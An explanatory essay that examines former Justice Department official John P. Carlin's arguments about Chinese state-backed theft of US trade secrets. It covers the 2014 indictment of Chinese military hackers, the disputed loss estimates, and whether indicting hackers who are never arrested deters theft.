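# John P. Carlin on Chinese economic espionage and the theft of technology

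## Carlin's career and his warnings about theft from US companies

John P. Carlin is an American lawyer who headed the National Security Division of the US Justice Department, which prosecutes terrorists and spies, from 2014 to 2016. Under Carlin, the division also pursued cases of technology theft from US companies. In May 2014 it brought the first US charges against members of a foreign military for hacking businesses. He has argued ever since that such theft is a crime like any other, that the Chinese state is behind much of it, and that it harms the whole country as well as the companies targeted.

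Carlin's view counts mainly because of the posts he has held. He started as a federal prosecutor in Washington and tried more than 40 cases to verdict, according to *John P. Carlin*, his biography at the law firm Paul, Weiss. He then coordinated the Justice Department's Computer Hacking and Intellectual Property Program, a group of about 240 specially trained prosecutors, and later served as chief of staff to FBI director Robert Mueller. At the National Security Division he supervised about 400 people. In January 2021 he returned to the department as acting deputy attorney general, its second-highest post, and after three months moved to a senior post under the new deputy. He left in 2022 and is now a partner at Paul, Weiss, where he advises companies, including OpenAI, on hacking and national security. He has therefore read case files that few of his critics have seen. He now earns fees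 from companies that worry about this threat, though he made most of the claims below while on a government salary.

### The two crimes

The charges come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets. The act defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The act created two offences, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) sets out what prosecutors must prove for each.

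Theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of title 18 of the US Code) is the ordinary commercial crime. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, intending to benefit someone other than its owner economically. They must also show that the defendant intended or knew that this would harm the owner, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. They don't have to show that anyone gained or lost anything.

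Economic espionage (section 1831) drops several of those requirements. Prosecutors need not prove intent to injure the owner or a link to commerce, and the benefit can be strategic or reputational instead of economic. They must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent, which is usually the hardest element to prove. A Chinese competitor, however large, counts only if the state controls it or it acts as the state's agent, and defendants who took Chinese state money have sometimes been charged only with theft of trade secrets (section 1832). Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for an individual, against 10 years and $250,000 for theft of trade secrets, though a court can impose higher fines if the gain or loss was large. The prison terms were the same when the Justice Department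 announced a conviction on both charges in *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* (2025).

Walter Liew, an electrical engineer, obtained a process DuPont had refined over decades for making a white pigment, and passed it to a large Chinese state-owned company. In early 2014 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, the first jury conviction for that offence, according to Carlin. If the buyer had been a private firm with no ties to the state, the foreign element would have been missing and the same conduct would have supported only the lesser charge.

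Carlin uses "economic espionage" more loosely than section 1831 defines it, to mean state-backed theft from companies in general. Convictions under that section are therefore a poor measure of the theft he warns about.

### The warning

Carlin gave his fullest early account of the warning three days after the May 2014 charges, in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings published the transcript as *Tackling Emergency National Security Threats Through Law Enforcement* (2014). In January 2016 he repeated the warning to a much larger audience in *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016), a segment of the CBS News television programme *60 Minutes*.

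Carlin told *60 Minutes* that the Chinese government picks industries it wants to develop and then steals the technology instead of out-researching its rivals. As evidence, he said that intrusions into US companies follow the publication of Beijing's economic plans. He said thousands of companies had been hit.

The sequence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the plans are so broad. Made in China 2025, the best known of them, covers ten sectors, including information technology, robotics, aerospace, clean energy and biotechnology. A thief interested only in money would steal from mostly the same sectors. Individual cases are stronger evidence. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a November 2025 report from a Washington technology think tank, describes the case of Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola who photographed her screen to copy formulas for can and packaging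 coatings. The companies that owned the formulas had spent about $120 million developing them. She and a Chinese corporate partner received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a company that would use the formulas, and in 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage.

But You's deal was with a company, and the state's part was to pay for the result. "State-rewarded" is probably a better description of cases like hers than "state-directed", which fits the military hackers. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies defend themselves, describes recruitment programmes that work the same way. They offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, so a great many people find theft worthwhile without anyone ordering it.

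Carlin's account of how broad the targeting is has held up well. Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a law firm's note, relays an FBI official's view that thieves now go after agriculture as well as the most advanced technology. The idea that China steals *instead of* innovating has aged badly, because China plainly does both. Mark Cohen, who was the US patent office's first attaché in Beijing, told the Senate in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China* (2026) that China now files about half of all international patent applications. Filings are a crude measure, and Cohen concedes that many past Chinese patents were of low quality. He also does not doubt that theft occurs.

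Carlin's best-known line is that this is "not a fair fight". He argued at Brookings that ordinary security products can keep out ordinary criminals but not attackers backed by a military budget, so companies need help from their own government.

*60 Minutes* featured American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, alongside Carlin. The company wrote the control software for wind turbines built by Sinovel, a partly state-owned Chinese firm that accounted for over 70 percent of its revenue. Its chief executive, Daniel McGahn, said that the company encrypted the software, kept it off the internet and gave only a few employees access to it. In 2011 its engineers tested a new version on Sinovel's turbines in China. They had programmed the software to shut down when the test ended, but the blades kept turning. When the engineers investigated, they found that the turbines were running software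 the company had not yet released.

An internal investigation led to Dejan Karabasevic, an employee in Austria. Sinovel had promised him a $1.7 million contract in return for the source code. He confessed and spent a year in jail. Sinovel, meanwhile, had stopped accepting shipments and stopped paying. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and about 600 of its almost 900 jobs. Much of that loss came from losing its main customer, which the theft made possible, so the $1 billion does not measure the value of the code itself. Sinovel went on to export turbines with the stolen software, including one to the state of Massachusetts, which paid with federal stimulus money. The Justice Department eventually won a conviction against Sinovel and a $59 million fine, according to Lyons.

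Any rival with $1.7 million and a willing employee could have carried out the theft without a state's help. The company had taken good precautions, but they failed against a bribe. The Chinese state became involved afterwards, when the authorities refused to investigate. McGahn then sued Sinovel in China for $1.2 billion, and 13 people at his company received an email that appeared to come from a board member, with an attachment that let intruders into the network. CrowdStrike, the security firm McGahn hired, attributed the break-in to Unit 61398, the Shanghai-based military unit whose alleged members Carlin's division had charged in 2014. The firm inferred from the list of recipients that the hackers wanted the company's legal strategy. If CrowdStrike was right, a mid-sized company was suing a competitor in the courts of a state whose military was spying on its legal plans. That is clearly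 unfair, but it is a narrower claim than the one Carlin makes.

Carlin claimed that this theft threatens national security as well as profits. The argument is that theft lowers the return a company can expect from research, so companies do less of it, and a country whose economy depends on innovation becomes weaker. No single theft has to matter to defence. Carlin said that Liew's pigment had no national security implication and "simply brings a profit". The argument therefore depends on the total losses, which would have to be very large and continue for years to concern the National Security Division and not just companies such as DuPont.

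By 2018 Carlin had widened the warning to include Russia and other adversaries. In *Dawn of the Code War*, written with the journalist Garrett Graff, he argued that the United States was in the "early stages of a Code War" that its leaders had not yet recognised, as Miller (2018) reported in *New book by former DOJ national security chief Carlin...* for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. He illustrated his complaint in the book by saying that Washington would have responded at once if Chinese soldiers had driven up to a Boeing plant and loaded its designs onto trucks.

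Reviewers found *Dawn of the Code War* better as an introduction than as a firsthand account. Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer, wrote in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that readers who knew the field could skip it, and that he had trouble finding Carlin's own part in the events. Another reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, noted how often Carlin quotes the *New York Times* and wished for more of what he had learned firsthand. Carlin's access is the main reason to take his word over an outsider's, but little of what he saw appears in the book. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book puts the cost of the theft at hundreds of billions of dollars, a figure that did not come from his case files.

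### Where the $300 billion came from

At Brookings, Carlin said that "some estimate" the yearly loss from stolen intellectual property at more than $300 billion, about equal to US exports to Asia. The comparison indicates that the estimate came from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private panel that had made the same comparison a year earlier. The IP Commission (2013) wrote that annual losses were likely to be comparable to exports to Asia, "over $300 billion", and that the exact figure was unknowable.

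(There is an older $300 billion. General Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, said in 2010 that thieves took about that much over computer networks each year, out of $5 trillion in US intellectual property, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013). The Commission endorsed another of Alexander's remarks, about the greatest transfer of wealth in history, but did not say that it took the number from him.)

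The Commission reviewed other people's studies and judged that the total must run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not publish a sum that adds up to $300 billion. One of those studies, from a US trade agency, put losses to Chinese infringement in 2009 at $48.2 billion. Its range was wide, from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion, because many firms could not work out what they had lost. Other studies counted pirated software and counterfeit goods. The Commission's total covered theft by every country, with China responsible for between 50 and 80 percent. The Commission also noted that nobody adds up trade-secret losses. Carlin was speaking about hackers who steal trade secrets, but the studies behind his number had mostly counted other things.

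The IP Commission's *The Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2017) gave a new estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion a year and this time showed the calculation. The low end is made up of $29 billion for counterfeit goods, $18 billion for pirated software and $180 billion for trade secrets. At the high end, trade secrets account for $540 billion, about nine-tenths of the total. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the trade-secret figure, which is simply 1 to 3 percent of US GDP.

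That percentage comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and a business group called CREATe, which estimated trade-secret theft from research spending and from illicit activity such as corruption and workplace fraud, without counting actual thefts. In GE's *Companies Mobilizing Against Trade Secret Theft*, CREATe's president conceded that accurate measurement was difficult but called the method "reasonable". *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a 2021 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that the true value of theft across borders is much smaller.

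The Niskanen Center's *Bad Math on Chinese IP Theft Is Used to Justify Trade War* points out that the US government's 2018 case for tariffs on China presented the Commission's worldwide total as China's share. Cohen, who had advised the Commission, told the Senate that he resigned partly because he believed its data was overstated.

Other estimates are far lower. *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, a 2018 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, put the loss from Chinese cyber espionage at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. This excludes theft by insiders, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that nobody knows the true loss.

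Other errors make the estimates too low. Victims keep quiet because they fear for their share price or their access to the Chinese market. Lyons adds that US accounting rules require companies to disclose only losses that are probable and that they can estimate, and losses from stolen secrets rarely meet both conditions. He thinks $600 billion is much too low. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *On Capitol Hill, China Themes Increasingly Center on Trade Theft, Espionage* reports his alternative of $1.5 trillion, which he scaled up from a German figure of about $300 billion for an economy one-sixth the size. His estimate is no better than the $600 billion one, because six times $300 billion is $1.8 trillion and the German study covered data theft of every kind.

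The best recent estimate of the damage measures the decline in exports rather than a dollar total. It comes from the economists Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026). They compared firms that spies robbed with firms that spies targeted without success. Only the robbed firms suffered, which is good evidence that the theft caused the damage. They also first estimated that US exports in targeted sectors fell by 60 percent over a decade, but have since lowered this to 40 percent. They are less sure of this industry-wide result, because Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the spying failed, and some of the American decline might have happened anyway.

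Even at 40 percent, this supports Carlin's claim of national harm better than the $300 billion figure did. It fits less well with his account of how the harm spreads, in which companies that expect theft become more cautious about innovating. Kao and Tadepalli looked for a related kind of caution, in how firms share knowledge, and found none. The firms patented with foreign inventors as often as before and did not change whom they hired. Lyons plausibly suggests that this is because executives focus on the next quarter's earnings, while a stolen design can take five years to become a rival product.

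## The line he draws between spying for the state and stealing for companies

Nearly every state spies, including the United States, so Carlin has to explain why Chinese military hackers should face criminal charges for it. He draws the line according to who benefits, treating a state's theft of secrets to protect itself as traditional espionage, which its rivals try to stop but also do themselves, and its taking of a company's designs to give to a competitor as a crime of theft. Carlin used this distinction to defend the charges of May 2014, though not everything in those charges fits it.

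### The 2014 indictment

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced that a grand jury in western Pennsylvania had indicted Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui, all allegedly officers of Unit 61398. Each faced the same 31 counts, covering 2006 to 2014. Most of the counts concerned the break-ins: one of conspiracy, eight of entering or trying to enter computers for commercial advantage and private financial gain, fourteen of sending code to damage computers, and six of aggravated identity theft. The other two were for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

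The victims were five companies and a trade union. The table follows the allegations in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014).

| Victim | Dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear power) | Building four power plants in China and negotiating terms with a state-owned company | Designs for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing; senior managers' emails about the Chinese company (2010–11) |
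| SolarWorld's US subsidiaries (solar panels) | Trade litigation, as US officials found that Chinese producers were selling below fair value | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production, and lawyers' advice on the litigation (2012) |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers, including those controlling access to its buildings (2010) |
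| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | A joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state-owned steel company | Login details for almost every employee (2012) |
| United Steelworkers (union) | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy (2012) |
| Alcoa (aluminium) | A new partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the deal (2008) |

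Prosecutors alleged that Wang, Sun and Wen did the hacking, while Huang and Gu ran the web domains behind it. In Alcoa's case, they alleged that Sun sent the company a deceptive email and that unidentified people then carried out the theft. Huang's other work is the best evidence that the unit had a commercial customer. Between 2006 and at least 2009, the unit allegedly assigned him to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industry. The same company was later the opposing party in the disputes with U.S. Steel and Allegheny.

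China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations "purely fictitious" within hours, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber security. A year earlier, a defence ministry spokesman had said the Chinese military had never supported any hacking, and China had challenged Washington to produce evidence that could stand up in court. Carlin said the indictment met that challenge, but a court can decide whether it did only if one of the five defendants comes to trial.

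### Why Carlin calls it theft

Carlin gave the argument in his Brookings speech and the questions that followed. It has five premises.

1. States may spy for their own security. Almost every country has an intelligence service, and Carlin did not object to a state finding out what another state is thinking, or using what it learns to conduct its diplomacy.
2. Taking a company's designs for the benefit of its competitor is theft. His example was a pipe that a company has spent heavily to design. A rival can buy it or steal it, and Carlin said that the hackers sometimes struck just before a purchase.
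3. No state publicly defends the practice. China denied the hacking, and did not claim a right to do it.
4. A uniform gives no exemption. If the trail led to an ordinary criminal gang, everyone would want a prosecution, and Carlin saw no reason to stop because the person at the keyboard was a soldier.
5. The United States forbids itself the same thing. Carlin, in *John Carlin's Speech at Brookings*, the prepared text, cited Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama had issued earlier that year. Under it, American agencies may not collect foreign companies' secrets in order to give US companies a commercial advantage.

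The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. A gang that broke into a foreign ministry would also be committing a crime, yet Carlin accepts that soldiers and spies do this. So a uniform does give some exemption, and a commercial purpose removes it. The whole argument therefore depends on establishing that purpose.

The fifth premise has the same difficulty. The United States spies on foreign companies when it sees a security reason to. John Mueller, a political scientist in the audience, asked whether the government would guarantee that none of what it learned reached American businesses. Carlin answered that "as a general rule" the government does not take information from other countries' companies to give to its own. In his speech, he pointed to oversight by all three branches of government, which is a real safeguard, but foreigners cannot check how well it works.

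### Silence as permission

Carlin also argued at Brookings that standing idly by would be "tacitly giving permission" to steal. In 2026 he expanded on this in Harvard Law School's alumni magazine by comparing it to an easement, the legal right to cross your lawn that someone gains by walking across it for long enough without objection. He said Chinese hackers had become so noisy that they plainly did not care about being caught, and that by tolerating them the United States was "creating an easement, creating a norm" with the force of international law.

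This is doubtful as a claim about law. Customary international law is unwritten and develops from what states do and their belief that the law permits or requires it. *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*, a Hoover Institution essay, treats both elements as essential. China engaged in the hacking but denied it, so it never asserted a right to do it. Carlin relies on those denials when he says that no state defends commercial theft. If no state was claiming the right, American silence was unlikely to create it.

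A looser version of the argument is more convincing, that silence can change what hackers expect to get away with even if it does not change the law. Kristen Eichensehr, a Harvard law professor, argues in the same magazine article that publicly condemning government hackers makes it clearer what is permissible. Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, adds that inconsistent responses may persuade an adversary that attacking has no predictable consequences.

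### The objections

Benjamin Wittes, the Brookings fellow who questioned Carlin after the speech, wondered whether this was a distinction that "only the U.S. could love". He contrasted the United States, which produces intellectual property, with China, a giant manufacturing economy, and asked why China couldn't define its national security to include the economic health of its companies.

Carlin replied with the comparison to a criminal gang. The comparison explains why an American prosecutor would bring the case, but Wittes had asked whether the line would hold up in an international argument. The objection is especially awkward for Carlin because he himself treats the theft of American companies' secrets as a threat to national security, and by that reasoning the health of Chinese companies is a security matter for China.

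Carlin could have replied that a state can consider its companies vital to its security and still accept limits on how it helps them. China publicly accepted such a limit in 2015, when Xi Jinping and Obama pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other confidential business information for companies' competitive advantage. *What Exactly Do the New PLA Indictments Accomplish?* (Webster, 2020) recounts that the G20 group of large economies endorsed the norm the same year. China did not always keep its promise, according to Bund, but by making it China gave up the argument that Wittes had offered on its behalf. The agreement, made after Carlin spoke, therefore settles this exchange in his favor.

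Carlin is less convincing on retaliation. Wittes said that Chinese law presumably forbids much of what the National Security Agency does, and asked how Washington would react if China started indicting the agency's officers. Carlin answered that he had charged particular people with stealing particular plans to benefit state-owned companies, and that the hacking charges specified commercial advantage. He called this a true distinction that the world recognises. But China does not have to draw the same line in its own courts. When an audience member asked about retaliation in kind, Carlin said that prosecution was one tool among several and that he hoped China would now stop, which did not answer the question.

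*China's Cyberespionage*, Greg Austin's 2015 critique of the American position, gives two reasons to take the danger seriously. The US law on trade secrets exempts lawful activity by American government bodies, so it protects American officials from the charge the United States brought against Chinese officials. American diplomats had also argued for years that courts should give foreign officials immunity for official acts, because other countries might otherwise stop giving it to Americans. Carlin's reply justifies his charges, but it would not protect an American officer indicted by China.

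Austin's larger complaint is about evidence. He doubts that Beijing had a policy of passing stolen commercial data to civilian companies, though he has no doubt that Chinese agencies took vast amounts of it, and he agrees that commercial espionage is a crime to prosecute. All the manufacturers in the indictment supplied the US armed forces, he writes, so the Chinese military had security reasons to break into them. Westinghouse, for example, supplied naval reactors. He also thinks it wildly improbable that the army translated more than a tiny fraction of what it took, and he suggests that any companies that did receive secrets may have bribed officers for them.

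The point about military suppliers would justify a lot of Chinese collection, but it is hard to see how it covers the emails of a steelworkers' union or SolarWorld's legal advice. Bribery is a more serious possibility. Prosecutors alleged that the unit assigned Huang to the steel company's work, so a corrupt arrangement would probably have involved his superiors. If the officers took bribes, they were still thieves by Carlin's test, and they also broke Chinese law. But the case would then be poor evidence that the Chinese leadership wanted the thefts, whereas Carlin's wider warning is about the Chinese state.

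### Trade disputes, personnel files and Equifax

The alleged theft of Westinghouse's pipe designs is the clearest example of what Carlin condemns, but it is unusual in the indictment. Austin notes that the single counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft both concerned Westinghouse. His conclusion that only one count in 31 dealt with the conduct Washington was complaining about is an undercount, because the eight counts of unauthorised access also specified a commercial purpose. Still, much of what the hackers allegedly took from the other victims was information about strategy or computer networks, not technology.

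The distinction is hardest to apply when the stolen information concerns strategy. Carlin accepts that states may spy to conduct their diplomacy, and trade disputes are partly diplomacy. A Chinese trade official would want to read the steelworkers' emails about a pending dispute, and so would a Chinese steelmaker. The theft was traditional espionage if the emails went only to the official, but the kind Carlin condemns if the official passed them to the steelmaker. When the state owns the steelmaker, the two readers may be hard to tell apart. In SolarWorld's case, prosecutors were careful to allege only that the files would have enabled a competitor to target the company, not that a competitor received them. The 2015 pledge covers confidential business information as well as trade secrets, but only where the thief intends to give companies an advantage, and that intent is much easier to infer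 from the theft of a pipe design than from the theft of a lawyer's memo.

The theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human-resources agency, is easier to classify. Washington blames China for it. The records could help a foreign intelligence service find officials to blackmail or recruit, but they have no obvious use to a company. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called the theft legitimate state espionage and said he would not have hesitated to take similar Chinese records, according to The Diplomat's *US Indicts 4 Members of Chinese Military for Equifax Data Breach* (2020). Hayden is right by Carlin's test. This counts in favour of the test, since a rule designed only to suit the United States would have condemned the theft.

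The Equifax breach is harder to classify. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four Chinese soldiers with breaking into the company, which keeps credit records, and taking the names, birth dates and social security numbers of nearly 150 million Americans. The charges included economic espionage. Attorney General William Barr, in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members* (2020), described the compiled data and the design of the database as Equifax's trade secrets, the product of decades of investment.

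Webster, who edited a project on Chinese digital policy, thought this stretched the meaning of the term. Equifax's data would be very useful for finding Americans to blackmail or recruit, but he could not see what a Chinese business would do with it. Barr mentioned two uses for the data, developing artificial intelligence and building "intelligence targeting packages", and the second is plainly traditional espionage. Although the victim was a company, Carlin's distinction depends on who receives the information, and the most likely recipient was the Chinese state.

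Barr gave a separate justification, saying that the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers or spies who act from abroad, but makes exceptions for stealing intellectual property for companies, robbing banks and interfering in elections. To these he added the "deliberate, indiscriminate theft of vast amounts of sensitive personal data of civilians". It is reasonable to want such a rule, because the records of nearly half the American population arguably should not be a normal target for spies in the way that government employees' files are. But the rule concerns scale and civilian privacy, and the 2015 pledge contains nothing like it. Webster warned that using economic espionage charges against everyday spying would make the next such charge look political, even if the theft was real.

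Carlin once told an audience at the Aspen Security Forum that the indictments in the campaign that began in 2014 were "a giant 'no trespass' sign". Webster asked what kind of sign the Equifax charges were meant to be. Carlin's two arguments lead to different conclusions about Equifax. If the test is who benefits, the hack looks like spying, and the United States should have treated it as it would want China to treat the National Security Agency. If silence gives permission, the United States had to object, or China would conclude that it was free to copy the records of half the country. But the second argument applies equally to the personnel files and to every other act of espionage that the United States discovers, so a prosecutor cannot use it alone to decide which hackers to charge.

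## The case for charging hackers who may never be arrested

None of the five officers charged in May 2014 has been tried, and the United States has no way to bring them from Shanghai. Carlin still thought the charges were worth bringing because he expected them to help increase the consequences China faced for theft, even if nobody went to prison. He took this approach from counterterrorism and explained it in "Detect, Disrupt, Deter", a 2016 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

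### A method borrowed from counterterrorism

As a young prosecutor of hacking cases, Carlin worked only with the criminal side of the FBI. In The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Tomayto, Tomahto*, a 2019 interview, he recalled that agents who moved to the intelligence side went to work in secure rooms and he never saw them again. When he joined the FBI director's staff, he learned that they had been watching Chinese theft from companies, which made his own cases "pale in comparison". Nobody was prosecuting it. Holding off on prosecution made sense during the Cold War, because a spy who doesn't know he is being watched reveals his methods and will believe false information. That reasoning fails when the spy is copying designs that a company can never get back.

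Terrorism prosecutors had already solved a version of this problem. Congress created the National Security Division in 2006 so that prosecutors and intelligence officers would work from the same information, and in 2012 the division took the same approach to hacking. It trained prosecutors from every US Attorney's Office as part of a National Security Cyber Specialists Network, and they met regularly with the FBI to review intelligence and investigative files. Carlin told the Brookings audience that by December 2012 the division was publicly predicting that the network would produce a case.

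The case had humble beginnings. There was no budget, so Carlin's division flew in a few prosecutors, put them "basically in a supply closet" and told them to see what they could make of the intelligence. Several US Attorneys turned the case down before David Hickton, in Pittsburgh, took it. Other departments foresaw all sorts of diplomatic trouble. Carlin's approach was to say that the decision to charge belonged to the attorney general alone, and to ask them only how to manage the consequences. (His interviewer, Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, called this at least half a bluff.)

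Criminal charges also require better attribution than intelligence work does. An analyst can often stop at the country responsible, but a prosecutor has to prove who was at the keyboard. Carlin said at Brookings that investigators can narrow the search by considering motive, including which competitor would want a particular file and why at that moment. Usually only the victim can answer that, so companies have to talk to investigators. He also told CBS News about an exhibit showing that the hacking surged at about nine in the morning, eased off over lunch and stopped in the evening. This is good evidence that the hacking was an office job, though it can't show which officer did what.

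Once investigators know who was behind a hack, the rest of the government can act on it. Wittes (2016), in *John Carlin Uses All the Tools*, quotes the article's list of options, which includes prosecution, Treasury sanctions, trade proceedings, diplomatic pressure and military cyber operations. Defense One's *Carlin* (2016) reports that Carlin wanted officials to choose among them as they did after a terrorist threat. Representatives of the Treasury, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies would meet in the White House Situation Room, hear the intelligence and each say what their agency could do. Carlin saw officials starting to do the same for hacking.

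### The deterrence argument

Carlin's central claim is that theft will stop when its expected harm to the thief exceeds its expected benefit. The expected harm is the sum of each possible bad consequence multiplied by its probability. For hackers who stay in China, the probability of arrest is tiny. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 24 cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners for hacking or online influence operations linked to states. US authorities or their partners had arrested 6 percent of those people.

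The illustration below uses that 6 percent. The other inputs are invented, and it treats the hackers and their sponsors as one thief.

| Illustration: one theft worth $10 million | |
|---|---|
| Chance that the theft leads to charges | 10% |
| Chance that a charged hacker is arrested | 6% |
| Cost to the thief of an arrest | $50 million |
| Expected cost of arrest (10% × 6% × $50 million) | $0.3 million |
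| Expected cost still needed to cancel the gain | $9.7 million |
| Other costs needed each time charges follow ($9.7 million ÷ 10%) | $97 million |

Even if the United States arrested 60 percent of the people it charged, the expected cost of arrest would rise only to $3 million, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from something other than arrest.

Carlin said in a speech at Harvard Law School in December 2015 that hackers named in public risk arrest whenever they travel and lose the anonymity that makes them useful to employers. But these harms fall on the hackers, while the state and its companies get the benefit of the hacking. A contractor can decline the work more easily than a soldier under orders, and there is some sign that exposure hurts contractors. Hinck and Maurer note that Boyusec, a Chinese firm, disbanded within about a month of the United States charging three of its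 employees with hacking in November 2017.

Sanctions are the only item on his list that could plausibly cost an offender $97 million. An executive order of April 2015 allows the Treasury to block the assets of hackers and of companies that knowingly receive or use the secrets they steal. A large exporter cut off from American banks could lose far more than any stolen design was worth. So Carlin's argument, followed through, is mainly for sanctions, with the indictment as groundwork. He came close to saying this at Harvard, where he said that perhaps the most important reason to investigate people who may never be caught is that attribution helps the government use other tools. But according to FedScoop's *DOJ official* (2016), he also told the Aspen Security Forum that public attribution was the "only" way to deter state hackers.

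### Proof, victims and defences

Carlin also claims that indictments have benefits that don't depend on deterring anyone. The first is public proof. Justice Department rules forbid prosecutors to seek an indictment unless they believe their admissible evidence would convict. An indictment therefore carries more weight than an anonymous official's word to a newspaper, although the grand jury that issues it hears only the prosecution's side. Allies seem to take indictments seriously. When the United States charged two men linked to China's Ministry of State Security in December 2018, twelve friendly governments issued statements condemning China's behaviour. Keitner (2019), in *Attribution by Indictment*, suggests that this effect on allies may prove to be the most tangible benefit of the practice.

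Carlin also hoped that victims would come forward once they saw the government act. Many had reasons to stay quiet. He recalls one company's general counsel who expected the business to stay profitable for about five more years before the theft destroyed it, and who planned to complain then. Some victims pressed for action before the 2014 indictment, but two years after it Carlin told an Aspen audience that the vast majority of companies still kept intrusions to themselves, according to Federal News Network. By 2019 his own clients were telling him that they would come in "in a heartbeat" if they thought the thief would face real consequences. Victims' willingness to report therefore depends largely on the same consequences as deterrence does.

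The last claim is that indictments help companies defend themselves. Identifying the hacker may prompt a firm to check its connection logs more closely, and US agencies have published technical details of Chinese and Russian hacking methods alongside charges. Such warnings are useful, but agencies can issue them without charging anyone.

### The 2015 pledge and what followed

For a while the strategy seemed to have succeeded. In September 2015, sixteen months after the indictment, Xi Jinping joined Obama in a pledge against hacking for commercial advantage. *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016), CSIS's notice for an event with Carlin, called the indictment "perhaps the most effective cyber-deterrent action ever taken by the U.S."

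Carlin gives the indictment only part of the credit for the pledge. In June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers steal data on American aircraft, at the request of the United States. Beijing knew, but the Justice Department stayed quiet to protect the extradition, even as reporters told Carlin that he would never arrest anyone. The sanctions order came next, and Carlin told the podcast that Xi agreed to negotiate because the Chinese had an "absolute belief" that Washington was about to use it against companies that had received stolen secrets. If he is right, the pledge supports the threat of sanctions at least as much as it supports indictments.

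Security companies reported a significant drop in Chinese theft from US firms after the pledge. In July 2016 Carlin said at Aspen that economically motivated intrusions by China's military had markedly decreased. Six months earlier, on a *60 Minutes* programme in which Carlin also appeared, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch had said that Beijing had moved responsibility for such intrusions from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Alperovitch also said that intrusions had continued the day after the two presidents shook hands. If he was right about the transfer, the military's hacking could have fallen much more than total theft.

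Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, propose two other explanations for the apparent drop: Chinese hackers got better at hiding, and Xi's drive against corruption stopped officers from hacking on the side. If the first is right, much of the drop was an illusion. This is plausible because American intelligence officials had predicted it. Carlin recalls Chris Inglis and Rick Ledgett warning before the indictment that it would improve the hackers' tradecraft, though they supported the case anyway because the existing approach wasn't working. Under the second explanation, the drop would be real but due to Xi's domestic politics. The charges may still have helped, since an indictment describing which officers did commercial work would have been useful to a leader trying to stop them.

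Keitner reasonably concludes that the cause remains unclear. American pressure most likely moved the hacking to a more careful agency and reduced it for perhaps two years.

The decline in hacking did not last. Prosecutors alleged that Boyusec's employees kept hacking until May 2017, though they did not accuse the Chinese state. In late 2017 and early 2018 researchers began to report that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was growing again. The charges of December 2018 described a twelve-year campaign against companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which gave the hackers a way into hundreds of firms at once. The secretaries of state and homeland security used that indictment to accuse China of breaking the pledge. Carlin did not object in early 2019 when Baker said the effect of the first case had probably not continued.

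The Justice Department has kept charging Chinese hackers, including a group of 12 contractors and police officers in March 2025. But few people now claim the charges have stopped the hacking. In 2026 Harvard Law School's alumni magazine called deterrence "something of a dud".

### Carlin's replies to his critics

At Brookings, Wittes suggested that an indictment without a realistic prospect of arrest was "very sophisticated legal PR". Carlin replied that the evidence was ready for a jury and that patience works. That same week a New York jury had convicted Abu Hamza al-Masri over a 1998 kidnapping in Yemen, and prosecutors had waited just as long for mafia bosses and drug traffickers. The comparison is only partly apt, because most fugitives eventually lose their protectors or enter a country where they can be arrested, while Chinese officers can spend their whole careers at home, protected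 by a powerful state. Publicity also makes arrests harder, because people who know about the charges stop travelling. Su's arrest worked partly because hardly anyone was talking about it.

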